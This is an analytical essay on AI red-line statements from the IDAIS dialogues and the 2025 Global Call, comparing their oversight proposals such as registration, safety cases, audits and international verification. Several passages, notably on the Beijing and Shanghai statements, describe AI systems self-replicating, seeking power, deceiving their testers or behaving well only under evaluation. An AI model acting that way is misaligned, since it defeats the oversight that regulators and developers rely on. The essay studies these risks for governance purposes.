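# What AI Red-Line Statements Ask For Besides Prohibitions: The IDAIS Statements and the 2025 Global Call

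## The statements, who signed them and how their demands can be judged

An AI red line is a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that its supporters want upheld regardless of the benefits of crossing it. A common example is a ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Since 2023, scientists and public figures have published several statements urging governments to agree on such prohibitions. Five come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two civil-society organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has by far the most signatories.

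To enforce a prohibition, somebody has to find out which AI systems are near the line, examine them, and act when one crosses it. So most signatories also ask for measures such as registers of powerful models, tests, outside inspection, research funding and an international body. These are accompanying measures, a term that covers anything in a red-line statement besides the prohibition itself. People disagree about whether the signatories have placed their prohibitions inside a wider system for managing risk or have named the lines and little else.

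### Six statements in under three years

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four scientists convened it: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell heads, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation. The press release of 31 October, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has nineteen names under the text, most of them academics. The signatories addressed both governments and AI developers on how to keep uncontrolled development of advanced AI from endangering humanity. They wanted "clear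 red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but they did not list any such lines.

The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, supplied the list. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined the founders. The signatories that IDAIS lists on its site also include people from Chinese industry, among them the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from an American company that trains frontier models. Their demands go mainly to governments, with some for developers, and concern the lines themselves and how to enforce them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial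 Intelligence* (2024) contains five prohibitions, which the signatories call non-exhaustive:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to copy itself, or to make itself better, unless people have expressly agreed to it and are helping. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
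- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

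The deception line differs in kind from the others because it protects the means of checking them. If a model can fool its testers, a clean result on weapons or cyberattacks is weak evidence of safety. The lines are also worded differently, which affects enforcement. Three concern what a system is *able* to do, which a laboratory can at least try to measure before release, while the power-seeking line concerns what a system does, which may only come to light afterwards. The weapons line could be read either way. None of the lines gives a numerical threshold for "unduly", "substantially" or "serious". The signatories knew this and called for methods to "operationalize these red lines" before any system came close to crossing one, which is itself a measure that accompanies the prohibitions.

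The Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, hosted the next meeting in Venice on 5 to 8 September 2024. The group was broader than before. Alongside the scientists, IDAIS lists former Irish President Mary Robinson, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the American developer Anthropic. They addressed their statement mainly to states. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains no new prohibitions. It refers back to the five Beijing prohibitions and mostly proposes measures to support them: emergency agreements between countries, proof of safety from developers, and research into ways of checking what developers and states claim.

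The Safe AI Forum organised the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories included Hinton, Yao, Bengio, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research academy. Their statement addressed the danger that AI systems deceive the people in charge of them and escape their control. It called for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines from the international community, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, acknowledges that much of this echoed earlier statements. In the newsletter's reading, the difference was that earlier signatories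 had placed the risks largely in the future, while these wrote that some present systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

The Global Call came two months later and sought a broader range of signatories. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. Welle (2025), in *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, reported the launch on 22 September, with a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer among the first signatories. The campaign's site, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now lists more than 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent individuals, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The call asks governments for an international agreement on red lines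 by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms".

Apart from that phrase, the signed text contains almost nothing on enforcement. It has four short paragraphs and contains no red lines. Examples appear only in the list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) underneath, where the organisers add that the campaign does not endorse any specific line and that the answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". Demands in the FAQ can therefore be credited to the organisers, but not to the three hundred signatories.

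The most recent of the six statements came out of the dialogues' meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the hosts as the Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the signatories as scientists and governance experts, including the four founders. They addressed states, above all the United States and China, on a narrower subject than before, the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. The full text, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), lists priorities such as testing before release, identity checks on users and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It does not use the words "red line", but it belongs in the series because it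 shows what the same group wants when it writes only about precautions.

Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all six statements, so the difference in detail between the IDAIS texts and the Global Call is hard to attribute to rival camps. In Venice they signed a page of governance mechanisms, and a year later they signed the Global Call, which has four paragraphs and almost no such mechanisms.

### The basic terms

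Most of the terms are easier to follow as a sequence of events that begins when a frontier developer (a company or institute that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) is about to train a new model.

The first duty would be registration, which means telling a public authority about any model or training run above a set size or capability. Size usually means compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The Beijing statement would accept either threshold. The earlier Oxford statement called for a capability threshold and extended registration to the sale and use of models and to open-source copies (IDAIS, 2023). That would cover far more people than the few companies that train the original models.

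The developer then tests what the model can do. Little more happens if the results are modest, but stricter checks begin if they pass an early-warning threshold, which is a level of capability set below a red line so that a model reaches it first. The signatories at Venice gave no example, but for the red line on weapons the threshold might be reliable help with a few difficult laboratory steps, well short of guiding someone through making a whole weapon.

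Past that threshold, the developer would have to give the authorities a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Test results alone are not enough, because they show only how a model behaved when tested, and a safety case has to explain why it will also behave acceptably the rest of the time. At Venice, IDAIS went beyond the general meaning of the term by asking for "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe.

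An audit is an inspection by outsiders of a developer's systems, staff and records to check its claims. Verification is the wider term for checking what a developer or a state says about its AI systems without relying on its word. Audits are one way to do that, and the Venice list also includes automatic logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. The distinction matters most between countries. A company under a national law can hardly refuse its auditor, but a government that suspects a rival of running a secret training project has no right to inspect the rival's data centre, so it needs a method that works without that right.

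### Three tests

A measure is *specific* if a reader can tell from it who must do what, and by when. It is *binding* if the law requires someone to do it. It is *operational* if people could carry it out with existing methods and institutions.

A demand can pass one of the three tests and fail another, as food hygiene rules show. Suppose a city requires every restaurant to keep cooked meat at 5°C or colder, record the fridge temperature each morning and evening, and show the log to an inspector who can close the kitchen. This rule passes all three tests because it specifies what the restaurant must do and when, the inspector can legally enforce it, and thermometers are cheap. If a trade association merely recommended the same routine to its members, the advice would be just as specific and workable, but nobody would have to follow it. A law that restaurants must "handle food responsibly"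 would bind everyone but wouldn't tell cooks what to do. A law requiring proof before each meal that the plate carries no harmful bacteria would be clear and enforceable, but no kitchen could comply with it.

All six statements fail the second test if one applies it literally. Private persons and organisations wrote them, and a signature from OpenAI's chief scientist or a Singaporean official does not commit OpenAI or Singapore. The signatories can at most propose duties for others. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, lists "enacted" dates for the IDAIS texts from Beijing, Oxford and Venice, but no legislature enacted them, and the word is the archive's label for a text that its makers have adopted.

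A test that every measure fails cannot distinguish between them, so it is more useful to ask whether the signatories want a measure required by law, and whether any parliament or treaty has since required it. The London signatories want the capability levels that trigger testing and delayed release written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", in the English text published by Tsinghua AIR. The Beijing signatories called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The figure makes this request more specific than most, but compliance would be voluntary.

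### Must, should and could

The verbs give a rough idea of how strongly the signatories want each measure. "Must" marks something they treat as indispensable, "should" a firm recommendation, and "could" an option they want considered. The Venice statement uses all three. It says frontier developers *must* demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. States *should* mandate regular testing for dangerous capabilities, with independent audits before release. For models beyond the early-warning thresholds, states *could* require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

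The most intrusive of these, a power for outsiders to halt a training run, has the weakest verb. Weaker wording may well have been needed to get thirty-odd people from rival countries and companies to sign the same statement, though IDAIS gives no reason for the choice.

The verbs are only a rough guide to how strong each demand is, because none of the groups defined them and the statements exist in more than one language. In the English version of the Oxford statement that CHAI published, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Chinese version on the same page uses 必须, "must", and adds that developers do this in order to obtain the regulator's approval, so it describes something close to a licence where the English makes a strong recommendation.

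## The IDAIS scientists' case for surrounding prohibitions with oversight

The IDAIS signatories think that a ban on dangerous AI will fail unless governments build a system of oversight around it. To enforce a ban, authorities need to know which models exist and have evidence beyond the company's word that each one is harmless. Someone also needs the power to shut a model down if the evidence suggests it is dangerous. The scientists want governments to have all this in place before any system comes close to a red line.

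The IDAIS scientists give their reasons briefly, mostly in clauses attached to their demands. According to IDAIS (2023), registration would give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". In Beijing, the signatories added that it should provide "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", so that the authority keeping the register could act on what it learns.

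The Beijing signatories also placed the onus on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. A new model, whose safety will often be unknown, would therefore stay unreleased until its developer had shown this. If regulators had to prove danger instead, a company could sell the model while they were still investigating.

FAR.AI, a non-profit whose founder Adam Gleave signed the first four IDAIS statements, explained the Venice proposals in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). It said that safety assurance is meant to keep developers from crossing the agreed lines, and that emergency preparations are needed because serious risks could emerge "rapidly and unexpectedly". This implies that the signatories do not expect prevention always to work. Concordia AI took a similar position at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where it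 raised the option of mandatory safety research, assurances and human oversight "until proven safe". It also wanted countries to develop shared protocols for responding to global risks, with special support for the Global South.

The signatories also cite precedent. In Beijing they recalled that scientists and governments had cooperated to avert nuclear war during the Cold War. In Venice they argued more narrowly that trusted methods of verification had allowed rival states to commit to specific agreements. The precedent is imperfect because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, which makes it harder to monitor than a missile silo that a satellite can photograph. The signatories seem to accept this, since they ask for research into ways of verifying claims about AI and do not suggest that adequate methods already exist.

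### How the parts connect

Most of the oversight design comes from the Venice statement. Suppose a company starts training a large model that may turn out to be good at virology.

The company registers the training run with its national authority, which then knows that the model is coming and whom to ask about it. The company then tests the model regularly. As long as the results stay below the early-warning thresholds, IDAIS would require only limited testing, so the heavier duties fall on a small number of models. If the thresholds are too high, a model could reach a red line before anyone has examined it properly, and if they are too low, the authority will spend its time reading safety cases for harmless systems.

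If the virology results pass the threshold, the company must write a safety case. For sufficiently advanced systems, the signatories want it to cover the organisation as well as the model, including staff incentives and who answers for mistakes. A sound design gives little assurance if managers earn bonuses for skipping checks. Auditors then check the safety case's claims, since officials would otherwise have only the company's account of itself. Without a safety case, the auditors would have no clear set of claims to check.

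The signatories want oversight to continue after release because they expect AI systems to interact with users and with one another in ways that are hard to predict. They suggest continuous automated assessment of the model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. They also want automatic checks on whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the safety case for the virology model assumed that only vetted laboratories would use it, and a check showed that it was answering anonymous users, the model would shut down.

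If something still goes badly wrong, national authorities would fall back on incident reports and a contingency plan they had prepared with other countries. They would also have "tripwires", a term IDAIS does not define but that usually means danger signs with a response decided in advance.

The checks described so far apply within one country, so a competitor abroad could train the same model without any. The signatories therefore want an international body where national safety authorities would agree on minimum measures and, in time, enforce them through penalties such as loss of market access. Their plan starts with national authorities, then coordinates them, and only "in the longer term" adds a global regime that could prevent the development of catastrophically dangerous models. Until then, a red line would be effective only in countries whose governments enforced it.

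The design also has a gap between training and release. Several of the Beijing lines concern what a system is *able* to do, so a developer could cross one in the laboratory before releasing the model. The Venice duty to demonstrate safety covers systems under development, but the safety case and audit that would put it into practice are due only before deployment. A model able to copy itself might leave the laboratory before its developer had started a safety case. The Oxford signatories had asked for proof of safety during training too, at least for the most advanced models. The nearest equivalent in the Venice statement is expert approval before "further training", which is only an option for states to consider.

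### From Oxford to Venice

The short Oxford statement already includes many of IDAIS's oversight proposals. It recommends registration, independent audits of developers' information security and model safety, and tracking of AI incidents. It calls on governments to cooperate on maintaining the ability to shut down a system and all its copies quickly and safely. It also calls on them to monitor large data centres, a recommendation that the Beijing, Venice and London statements do not repeat.

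The later statements also dropped the demand that developers give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave, both in outside evaluations and after release. A wrong prediction would be useful to a regulator even if the behaviour did no harm, because it would show that the developer did not understand its own model. A safety case serves a related purpose, since the developer has to set out its reasoning in advance.

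The Oxford statement had no list of red lines and proposed no international institution beyond a "coordination process". The Beijing signatories followed their five prohibitions with a "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement", which has sections on governance, measurement and evaluation, and technical collaboration. They kept Oxford's call for registration and extended it to training runs, so that a government could learn of a model before it was finished. They also kept the burden of proof on developers and gave rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of what might meet it. These standards are very different, since a company can run a rigorous evaluation in weeks, but nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a large language model will never deceive its makers.

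The main addition in Beijing was pressure on countries. IDAIS proposed that a country's access to global markets should depend on whether an international audit found that its regulations met global standards. This audit of governments is the only one in the Beijing text. The text omits the outside inspection of companies that the Oxford signatories had wanted, as well as incident tracking and the shutdown of all copies.

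Six months later, in Venice, the signatories returned to company audits and incident reporting, and sorted their demands into three processes. Emergency preparedness covers registration, disclosure, incident reports, tripwires and contingency plans. The safety assurance framework covers what developers have to show before release and what happens afterwards. Verification research would produce methods for checking the claims of developers and, eventually, of other states. This research addresses a gap in the Beijing roadmap, which had relied on an international audit without explaining how auditors would get the information they needed. To keep the research independent, IDAIS wanted researchers around the world to do the work, with funding from many governments and philanthropists.

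The Venice statement also suggests that states could help establish a personal duty for AI engineers to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers. This would cover people inside a company who know about a problem that an auditor has missed. The signatories did not say who would discipline an engineer for breaking the duty.

Other demands became vaguer or narrower. The earlier signatories had wanted a precise share of research budgets to go to safety, but the Venice text calls for a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The shutdown power also narrowed to automatic shutdown of a model that someone operates outside its intended setting.

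### Shanghai and London

By July 2025 the signatories were worried that an AI system could threaten oversight by behaving well only during tests, which would undermine any safety case that relies on the results. The official summary of the Shanghai statement on the IDAIS site lists three demands that address this problem.

The demand for safety assurance largely repeats the Venice statement, calling for rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and monitoring before and after deployment. The demand for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" includes an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The last demand is for systems that are safe by design, meaning that developers build safety in from the start rather than add it to a finished model. If researchers succeeded, regulators would depend less on tests that a deceptive model could fool.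 The Beijing signatories had already mentioned mathematical proofs, and the Venice statement had called for foundational research, but in Shanghai safety by design became one of the main demands.

The red lines may also have shifted from abilities to behaviour. Most of the Beijing lines were about abilities, whereas Concordia AI describes the Shanghai lines as "behavioral", and the official summary refers to actions that AI must never take. A developer could comply with a behavioural line even if its model had a dangerous ability, provided the model never used it. That would permit more models than the Beijing wording does, and it would make monitoring after release much more important, since a test for the ability would no longer be enough to determine compliance.

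The summary is only a paragraph long, so its omission of registration, safety cases and market access does not show that the signatories had given them up. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* overstates what was new by crediting the Shanghai meeting with the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. The Oxford signatories had already written in 2023 that advanced AI needed sufficient human control.

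Around the same time, signatory Andrew Yao told the outlet that nobody can predict how profoundly AI will change society, but that people everywhere can have a better life if governments implement safety governance well. Geoffrey Hinton, another signatory, proposed in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* that each country do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. This fits the Venice idea of treating safety as an area of cooperation, separate from competition over AI capabilities. A country can publish a method for controlling AI without giving its rivals a stronger model, at least when the method does not reveal how the model works.

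The London statement of April 2026 is more pessimistic. In the English text from Tsinghua AIR, the signatories expect that within a year, non-state groups with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities, and they consider some damage likely because preparation has lagged. Much of their list therefore concerns defences outside the AI companies. They want governments to harden critical infrastructure, replace ageing software and improve the detection and containment of biological attacks.

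The statement includes testing before release, but not registration, safety cases, audits of developers or a new international body. Governments and developers would also agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger tests and a delay, which is close to an early-warning threshold. The signatories now ask the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to look for cyber and biological dangers, and no longer ask developers to prove that their systems are safe. For biology, they propose tiers of oversight like the biosafety levels of laboratories, with early access for the authorities, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

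The London statement also shows how hard it is to apply a red line to an ability with good uses. The signatories wrote that frontier systems can already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. On that description, some models are close to the Beijing line on autonomous cyberattacks, if not over it. Yet the signatories neither mention that line nor ask anyone to shut the models down. They propose that developers give trusted defenders early access, so they can fix the weaknesses before criminals get the same tool. They also propose that developers verify the identity of users of the most capable systems.

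Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and the London text calls such releases irreversible. Once a dangerous open model is out, the Oxford demand to terminate every copy is therefore impossible to meet, which leaves only precautions before release. For biology, the signatories suggest removing the most hazardous material from the training data, but admit that this is not a lasting solution by itself.

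They close with an argument for people who care more about AI's benefits than its risks. They wrote that Chernobyl damaged the nuclear industry for decades, even though modern reactors are far safer, and that an AI catastrophe could destroy public trust in the same way.

The table compares the five statements. A dash means that the measure is absent from the text or, for Shanghai, from the official summary.

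| Measure | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 (summary) | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | Models and training runs above a compute or capability threshold | Part of a minimum set of measures for all states | – | – |
| Early-warning threshold | – | – | Triggers stricter assurance | – | Cyber thresholds trigger testing and delayed release |
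| Proof from developers | Before release, and during training for the most advanced models | Evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs | Safety case | Safety assurance through evaluations and red-teaming | – |
| Outside checks | Audits of developers | International audit of national regulations | Audits of developers, with expert approval as an option | – | Evaluation by governments |
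| Monitoring after release | Incident tracking | – | Automated assessment, incident databases and run-time checks | Monitoring of advanced models | Monitoring for misuse |
| Response to danger | Shutdown of the system and all copies | Levers against distribution and operation | Contingency plans, tripwires and automatic shutdown | – | Delayed release, access limits and stronger defences |
| International arrangements | Coordination process | Institutions with enforcement mechanisms, and market access | Body of national safety authorities, and market access | Body for standards and verification | Coordination, above all between the US and China |
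| Research | One third of AI research budgets | One third of AI research budgets | Global funds for safety and verification | Safe-by-design systems | Stronger safeguards and defences |

### Firmer towards developers, softer towards states

In the English texts, the demand that developers prove their systems safe became firmer over the first year, from "should" at Oxford to "must" at Venice, while the demands on states weakened. The Beijing signatories wrote that access to global markets "should" depend on meeting global standards. In the Venice text, restricting access is an example of how states "can" enforce the rules on one another, the international body "could" set standards over time, and verification methods "may" one day let states check each other's claims. Even the Venice statement's three central processes are ones that the international community "should consider setting up".

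The Venice signatories used "must" when writing about states, but mostly for things states were already doing. They wrote that states must fund their AI safety institutes properly, continue to hold summits, and "go further than they do today". The last demand is too vague for anyone to tell whether a government has met it. The most urgent wording in the Beijing statement is about domestic registration, which "we should immediately implement". That statement uses "must" twice, and neither use gives a government or company a specific duty. Its signatories wrote that the international scientific community, their own profession, must work together on the problems that advanced AI creates, and that collaboration between scientists and governments on safety must continue and grow.

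The London statement hardly uses the word "must", and never applies it to a particular government or company. It says that developers and governments "should" do nearly everything on its list, and that cooperation between developers and international bodies such as Interpol "would be welcome". The official summary of the Shanghai statement uses firmer language about requiring assurance from developers, but the organisers wrote that summary, and its wording may not match the strength of the signatories' own.

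The scientists propose some strict rules in mild language. The Oxford signatories "recommend" mandatory registration. The London signatories write that governments "should coordinate" on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the screening would be compulsory for the companies that make the DNA.

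## The Global Call's case for agreeing on prohibitions first

The Global Call's organisers want governments to agree first on what AI must never do, and to settle most of the oversight afterwards. They expect rival states to accept a few prohibitions long before they accept each other's inspectors. The organisers also have ideas about oversight, some of them strict, but they put these in the FAQ and later reports.

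### What the signatories endorsed

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for red lines that are enforceable as well as "clear and verifiable." It also asks that they build on and enforce existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that every provider of advanced AI is accountable to the same thresholds.

The point about companies is the most concrete. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The organisers' launch post, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, points out that nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none. A cautious developer may then fall behind a careless one. Shared thresholds would remove that disadvantage if somebody enforced them.

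The call names no regulator, test or penalty, and "robust" enforcement could mean a panel that reads annual reports or inspectors who can shut down a data centre. Nor does the text use the word "binding", although the campaign's press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), presents the call as a warning about a world "without binding international rules". A government that signed a declaration and promised to report on it each year could claim to have done what the signatories asked, and critics would have little more than the word "robust" to cite against it.

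### What the organisers added

Arthur Grimonpont drafted the FAQ, and Niki Iliadis, Su Cizem and Tereza Zoumpalova revised it. Iliadis, who directs global AI governance at The Future Society, is one of the campaign's two lead organisers. The FAQ describes three levels of enforcement, which the organisers think governments would likely combine.

The top level is a treaty that would give countries common rules, so that a company could not escape them by moving to a country with laxer ones. The organisers do not say how many countries would have to join, or what members would do about a country that stayed out. A treaty without the United States and China would not cover most frontier developers.

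Each government would then write the treaty into national law and create a regulator to license advanced AI systems, carry out mandatory safety audits and impose severe penalties. Licensing is stronger than the register that IDAIS proposed because a regulator can refuse a licence. The FAQ does not define "advanced" or specify what auditors would examine or how large the penalties would be. It is also unclear whether a developer would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. The timing matters because one of the FAQ's example lines bans even the development of systems that can copy themselves without permission, and a licence required only at release would come too late to enforce that ban.

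The organisers suggest an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new body would write standard audit procedures and independently verify that AI systems from any company or country comply with the red lines. The organisers think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help. They do not say whether inspectors could enter a laboratory without its owner's consent, or whether rival states would trust the inspectors with details of their best models.

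The FAQ also names three pillars for any future treaty: a clear list of prohibitions, robust verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee implementation. The campaign has put off writing the list. The states that joined the treaty would set up the body that supervises them. Its independence would depend on who appointed and paid its staff, and the organisers do not discuss this.

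Supporters describe this body's powers in different ways. In the FAQ, it would "oversee" the treaty. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO wanted it to "monitor and enforce". At the launch, Iliadis told reporters that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth" to define, monitor and enforce the lines, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*. An overseer might only publish a report on a country that broke the rules, while an enforcer could punish it. An institution that defined the lines might be able to add new ones without going back to governments. Many states that would tolerate the reports would probably reject the other two powers.

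The FAQ omits several of the IDAIS measures, including registration, safety cases and a fixed share of research budgets for safety. A World Economic Forum (2025) article on red lines, published in March 2025, had already listed registration, licensing and certification as ways to secure compliance before deployment, and suggested a safety case as part of certification.

### A timetable that ends with negotiations

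The organisers planned to use diplomatic meetings that were already scheduled. A "coalition of the willing", perhaps of countries from the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish a brief on which lines are technically clear and verifiable. States could then endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The UN Global Dialogue in Geneva could consult more widely and publish a fuller set in July.

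The organisers hoped for one of two results by the end of 2026. Either states would start work on a General Assembly resolution that welcomed the red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of ministers would issue a statement opening talks on a binding treaty.

Even if the organisers' plan had fully succeeded, governments would only have started negotiating an agreement, whereas the signed text called for one with robust enforcement mechanisms by the end of 2026. A list of prohibitions was achievable on this timetable, but the licensing regime and the inspectors could only come later, under a treaty that nobody had begun to write.

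### Why the organisers kept the text short

The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, similarly said at the launch that if countries cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI, "they must at least ..." (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

The Global Call has a serious argument for agreeing on prohibitions first, because two governments that disagree about almost everything in AI policy can still both want to stop a terrorist from engineering a virus. Fearing the same outcome is enough for them to agree on a prohibition, but to agree on inspections, each also has to decide which laboratories the other's experts may enter and what they may see there, which is where rivals have most to hide. If talks start with inspections, they may collapse before reaching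 the prohibitions that both sides would have accepted. The 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons also supports the argument, since the two countries reached it without setting up any way of checking it.

A short text also attracts more signatories. In the discussion under the launch post, the organisers said they chose not to centre the call on "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they see as the step before most of the worst outcomes and which policymakers found more concrete. Listing individual red lines would have caused similar trouble, since even the core team was unsure how to word them. A paragraph on the powers of auditors would presumably have put off some signatories too.

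The organisers want scientists and diplomats to define the lines together. This is sensible because a former president or a Nobel laureate in economics can judge that nobody should build an AI that helps make biological weapons, but has no special knowledge of how to test a model for that ability. The tests will also change as models improve. Treaties are slow to amend, so it makes sense to keep technical details in documents that experts can update.

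The IAEA's history lends this order some support. According to Lawfare, scholars have argued that countries could create the agency only once they agreed that the nuclear threat was real and agreed on how to define it. By then, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. The Global Call's signatories want governments to reach a similar agreement about AI before a comparable disaster.

### What a short text can hide

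The danger is that people agree on the words "red lines" and "enforcement" while wanting different things from them. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), from another civil-society group, also recommends red lines as a realistic way forward, but it defines them as bans on systems and uses that threaten human rights. The IDAIS scientists were mainly concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These priorities are compatible, but they require different inspectors. Biologists need access to a model to find out whether it can help design a virus, while anyone checking whether a police force uses AI for mass surveillance needs access to the police force itself.

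*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy site in the month of the launch, invited readers to join the campaign. It recommends a framework convention, a type of treaty that usually sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. It also presents red lines as groundwork for cooperation on standards, incident reporting and emergency plans. These positions match the organisers' order of work. The article departs from that order by placing the burden of proof on developers, as the IDAIS scientists do, because this requires precise definitions from the start.

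Experts would arrive at a definition by describing behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. Self-replication is fairly easy to define because it consists of identifiable actions, but power seeking is harder. The article suggests defining it as an action that leaves a system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That definition might cover an AI assistant that rents extra computing power to finish a harmless job for its user, an example the article itself gives of how hard the line is to draw.

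Once experts have defined a line, developers have to prove that their models don't cross it. The article says that for many current language models, they "probably" cannot. Nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to give a confident guarantee, and the models learn by imitating people, who do many unsafe things. Measuring ordinary error rates is not enough, because attackers deliberately search for the rare prompt that makes a model misbehave. The article proposes setting the requirement anyway, as regulators do for nuclear power, and letting developers find a design that meets it.

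If governments applied this rule strictly, they would keep many of today's chatbots off the market. The signatories from OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not mean to endorse that, and probably not all the others did either. The text they signed does not specify a burden of proof, so they never had to decide whether to endorse such a strict rule. Negotiators would have to address the burden of proof, possibly after their governments had already announced an agreement.

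The organisers cited the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that hostile states can cooperate. A reader of the launch post objected that the convention had no verification measures and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme right after signing it. The organisers replied that they had included enforcement and verification in the call for this reason, and that an IAEA for AI with access to companies would already help a great deal. They had therefore considered the convention's weakness, but their reply doesn't resolve the problem of agreeing on prohibitions first. States agreed to ban biological weapons and left verification for later, and talks on adding it collapsed in 2001.

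### What the workshops added

The campaign held six workshops in five countries in its first six months, with representatives of governments including Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. The organisers report in the current FAQ that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the organisers convened the workshops and participants may well have read the FAQ, whose examples cover much of the same ground. People who agree that cyberattacks are dangerous may also disagree about who should inspect the companies.

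The London workshop produced more on that second question. It took place on 4 December 2025 as part of The Future Society's yearly conference, the Athens Roundtable, and brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of AI safety institutes and frontier developers. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the discussion without naming speakers and says that the specific recommendations do not represent full consensus.

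The participants broadly agreed that governments should not wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred to put red lines into public procurement, financing conditions and the rules of particular industries, and to have regulators use the laws they already enforce on data, consumers and competition. For weapons of mass destruction, several participants wanted courts to extend existing conventions to AI because a new treaty might be weaker. The conference summary, The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), similarly emphasizes strengthening existing international forums more than creating new institutions. The FAQ, by contrast, puts a treaty first and calls for a new international body to verify compliance.

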